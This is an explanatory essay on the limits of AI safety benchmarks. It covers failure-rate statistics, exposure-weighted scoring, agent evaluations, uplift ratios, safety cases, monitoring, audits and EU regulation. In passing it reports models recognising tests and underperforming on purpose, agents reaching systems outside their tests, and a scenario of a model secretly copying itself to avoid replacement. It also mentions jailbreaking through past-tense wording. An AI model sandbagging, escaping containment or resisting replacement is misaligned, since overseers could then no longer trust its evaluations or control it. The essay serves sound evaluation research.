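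All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of what the model will meet in use. Suppose a model fails only in long conversations, which make up 1% of its use, and that it fails in 5% of them. A suite of single questions will find nothing, whether it has a thousand prompts or a billion. In a million uses a day, there will be

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 500$$

failures. Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption in another way. People who want a harmful answer search for wordings that work and share them, so one weakness that a suite missed can account for thousands of failures.

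Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest making scores better reflect real use by multiplying a model's failure rate for each hazard by how often people raise that subject. They illustrate this with a public collection of real chatbot conversations and refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model.

| Subject | Requests refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
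|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and abuse | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The paper gives 11,500 and 1,200 per million for the last two rows, but these figures do not follow from its formula. The benchmark's failure rates differ by a factor of about nine, but the estimated numbers of unrefused requests differ by a factor of about 800. The estimates assume that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's. Also, an unrefused request does not always lead to harm.

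Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad. An insulting joke and a workable recipe for a nerve agent would each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

A benchmark score that weights failures by exposure and severity does not show which model is safer, because it also depends on how many people use each one. In a trial benchmark of replies to American teenagers about mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time in suicide-attempt scenarios. They put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because they estimated that it reached far more teenagers. That figure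 could help a public health agency decide where to intervene first, but it would be of almost no use to a parent choosing between the two models.

### Dangers and settings that suites leave out

A suite can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, unless it includes a way to look for new ones. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks each one tests for.

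| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with test cases fixed in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Known kinds of risk, with a search for new examples | 33 | 16% |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety risks | 5 | 2% |
| Unforeseen behaviour | 2 | 1% |

Assigning a benchmark to one of these categories takes judgement, and the team describes its counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for a few disputed cases to matter. Only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they do not cover.

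Fixed test cases can miss even a known risk if they don't include the wording that gets past a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites research in which people got around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Yu and colleagues report that 68% of the benchmarks also simplify the setting to a single message and a single reply. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet the models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

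The gap between benchmark scores and safety is wider for agents. Many safety tests describe a hypothetical situation to a model and score its answer. In one, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do.

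They compare two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short text saying that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked to choose. In the realistic version, an agent receives a stream of office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, some files and an email that mentions the replacement. Nobody points out the opportunity or lists the options, so the agent would have to notice the opportunity itself, decide what to do and carry it out with its tools over many steps.

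These differences are good reason not to assume that a model's answers predict its actions, but they do not establish how often the two diverge, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept is an open empirical question. The results from R-Judge and AgentHarm provide only slight evidence on it. Models that were good at recognising safe records were neither more nor less likely than others to do harmful tasks, but the two benchmarks also cover different subjects, so the lack of a relationship may not be due to the difference between judging and acting.

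Testing a model alone also leaves out the people who use it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. Some participants would attempt a task with a search engine and other ordinary tools, some would also have the model, and the model would attempt the task alone. The main result is the ratio

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without it}} .$$

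If people with the model do five times as well as people without it, $U$ is 5.

In a medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people using a model did much worse than the model alone. A test of a model's dangerous knowledge overstates the danger if would-be criminals have the same trouble using the model, and understates it if they can correct the model's mistakes.

The ratio is easy to misread when few people succeed without help. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give $U = 5$, although the second creates a hundred times as many additional successes. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes $U$ infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat infinity as a sign of a new and serious danger, which is sensible if the success was not a fluke. Reporting both success rates along with the ratio would prevent most misunderstandings. The experiments also have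 to use harmless substitutes for the real tasks, so researchers need to check that success on the substitute predicts success on the real task.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that models in experiments have also deliberately underperformed on evaluations. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining $n(1-r)$ tests reveal anything about its behaviour in use, so after a clean result the bound becomes

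$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-r)} .$$

If the model recognises 90% of 1,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and adding similar tests does not help. Testers do not know $r$, the fraction of tests the model recognises. It has also proved difficult to keep agents inside a test, and in several incidents in 2026 agents reached computer systems outside the test.

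### The case for safety suites

None of these limits prevents a suite from detecting that a model has become worse. Suppose the current version of a chatbot fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts and an update fails on 30. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1000}} \approx 0.006,$$

so the rise of two percentage points is about three times what chance would typically produce. The developer has a reason to stop and investigate even if the prompts do not resemble real use. It is much cheaper to find such a problem overnight with a suite than to hear about it from users.

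A failed safety test is more informative than a passed one. If a model explains how to make a poison when a tester asks, the developer knows that the model can do so and that at least one wording works. A thousand refusals establish much less, because another wording may succeed.

Suites can also support comparisons for a specific danger. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test that uses three common tricks to try to get a model to answer forbidden requests. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, the rank correlation between the two was 0.72, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both test compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is some evidence that AgentHarm measures what it is supposed to, though not evidence about resistance to hidden instructions or safety as a whole.

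Developers of a suite can prevent much misunderstanding by describing its scope. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, does this for AILuminate, which grades chatbots on their replies to prompts in a fixed list of hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons specifies the hazards and the kind of exchange the benchmark covers, and warns that a good grade does not mean a system is safe. This comes close to the practice Raji and colleagues recommend. A buyer can use the grade to reject a chatbot that readily helps with violent crime, then test separately for dangers outside the list. The description is useful only if it accompanies the grade, and a company could still advertise the grade alone.

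### Safety cases, monitoring and outside audits

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation usually justify operating a dangerous system with more than a test score. They may write a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of running a system in a given setting are acceptable. Some AI companies now refer to safety cases in their published plans for managing risk.

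The clinic that wants a language model to sort patients' messages could break its safety case into claims like these.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program marks nearly all urgent messages as urgent. | A test on the clinic's own messages, labelled by nurses |
| Text in a message cannot trick the program into marking it routine. | A benchmark of hidden instructions, plus attempts by a hired tester |
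| A nurse reads every message marked routine by the next day. | Staff rotas and records of when nurses opened messages |
| The program cannot send replies or change medical records. | An inspection of its permissions |
| Staff will notice if the program gets worse. | A weekly check of a random sample of messages |

A benchmark supplies part of the evidence for one row. The third and fourth rows concern the clinic's procedures and software, which no test of the model alone could assess, but they may protect patients more than a slightly better model would. As with Kane's bridge, one unsupported claim can make the whole argument fail, and a critic can see which claim to challenge.

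A safety case can still be wrong, because its writers want the system approved and may overlook a hazard. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, although other safety-critical industries often have to give such assurances. A safety case for a general-purpose model therefore has to rest partly on limits on what the model can access and who can use it.

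Monitoring a system in use avoids the question of whether tests resemble use, and it provides far more cases. A model with a million uses a day reaches three million in three days, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million if nothing goes wrong. But this works only if somebody would notice a failure. If monitoring detects one failure in ten, a clean record over three million uses allows a rate of

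$$\frac{3}{0.1 \times 3{,}000{,}000} = 0.00001,$$

or ten failures a day. Many failures, such as bad medical advice that a person follows at home, may never come to the developer's attention. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened, so it suits errors that people can correct much better than it suits help with a biological weapon. A developer can limit the damage by starting with a small number of users.

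Another weakness is that developers choose their own tests and know far more about their models than anyone else. An outside auditor with enough access can check whether test items were in the training data and whether the developer followed its own rules, and can run tests the developer did not choose. Bengio and colleagues report that people often consider risk assessments more likely to find problems when they include independent review. They also caution that failing to find a risk does not make the risk low, particularly when testers have little access or time. An audit is therefore easier to interpret when the auditors publish what they could and could not examine.

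### Benchmarks in regulation

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* lists several places where the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks. Developers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, will have to meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and benchmarks are likely to play a large part in showing that they do. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act also provides for benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", a classification that brings extra obligations.

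Benchmarks are only part of what regulators use. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider set of measures that China, the EU and the United States have called for or begun to introduce, including safety evaluations, published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary when their report appeared in February 2026. Companies and governments relied partly on evaluations in important decisions about releasing models, but there was no established way to check before release whether a developer was right to judge a risk acceptable.

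The two uses of benchmarks in the AI Act need different evidence. A regulator may use a capability score to decide which models need closer examination, in which case a score that is somewhat too high mostly creates extra work for the developer. But if a regulator accepts a safety score as proof that a system meets a requirement, an inflated score can leave the public exposed to a danger that nobody examines further. This second use therefore needs evidence about the particular system in its intended setting, including how people will use it and what happens when it fails.

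If a high capability score triggers extra obligations, developers have a reason to want a low one. This is the opposite of the usual worry about benchmarks, that a company will train its model to do well on the test. A company could lower the score by leaving out tools or prompts that would help the model, and some models can underperform without anyone outside the company noticing. The regulator should therefore run the test itself or have an independent tester do so, with enough access to find out how well the model performs when testers try to get the best from it.
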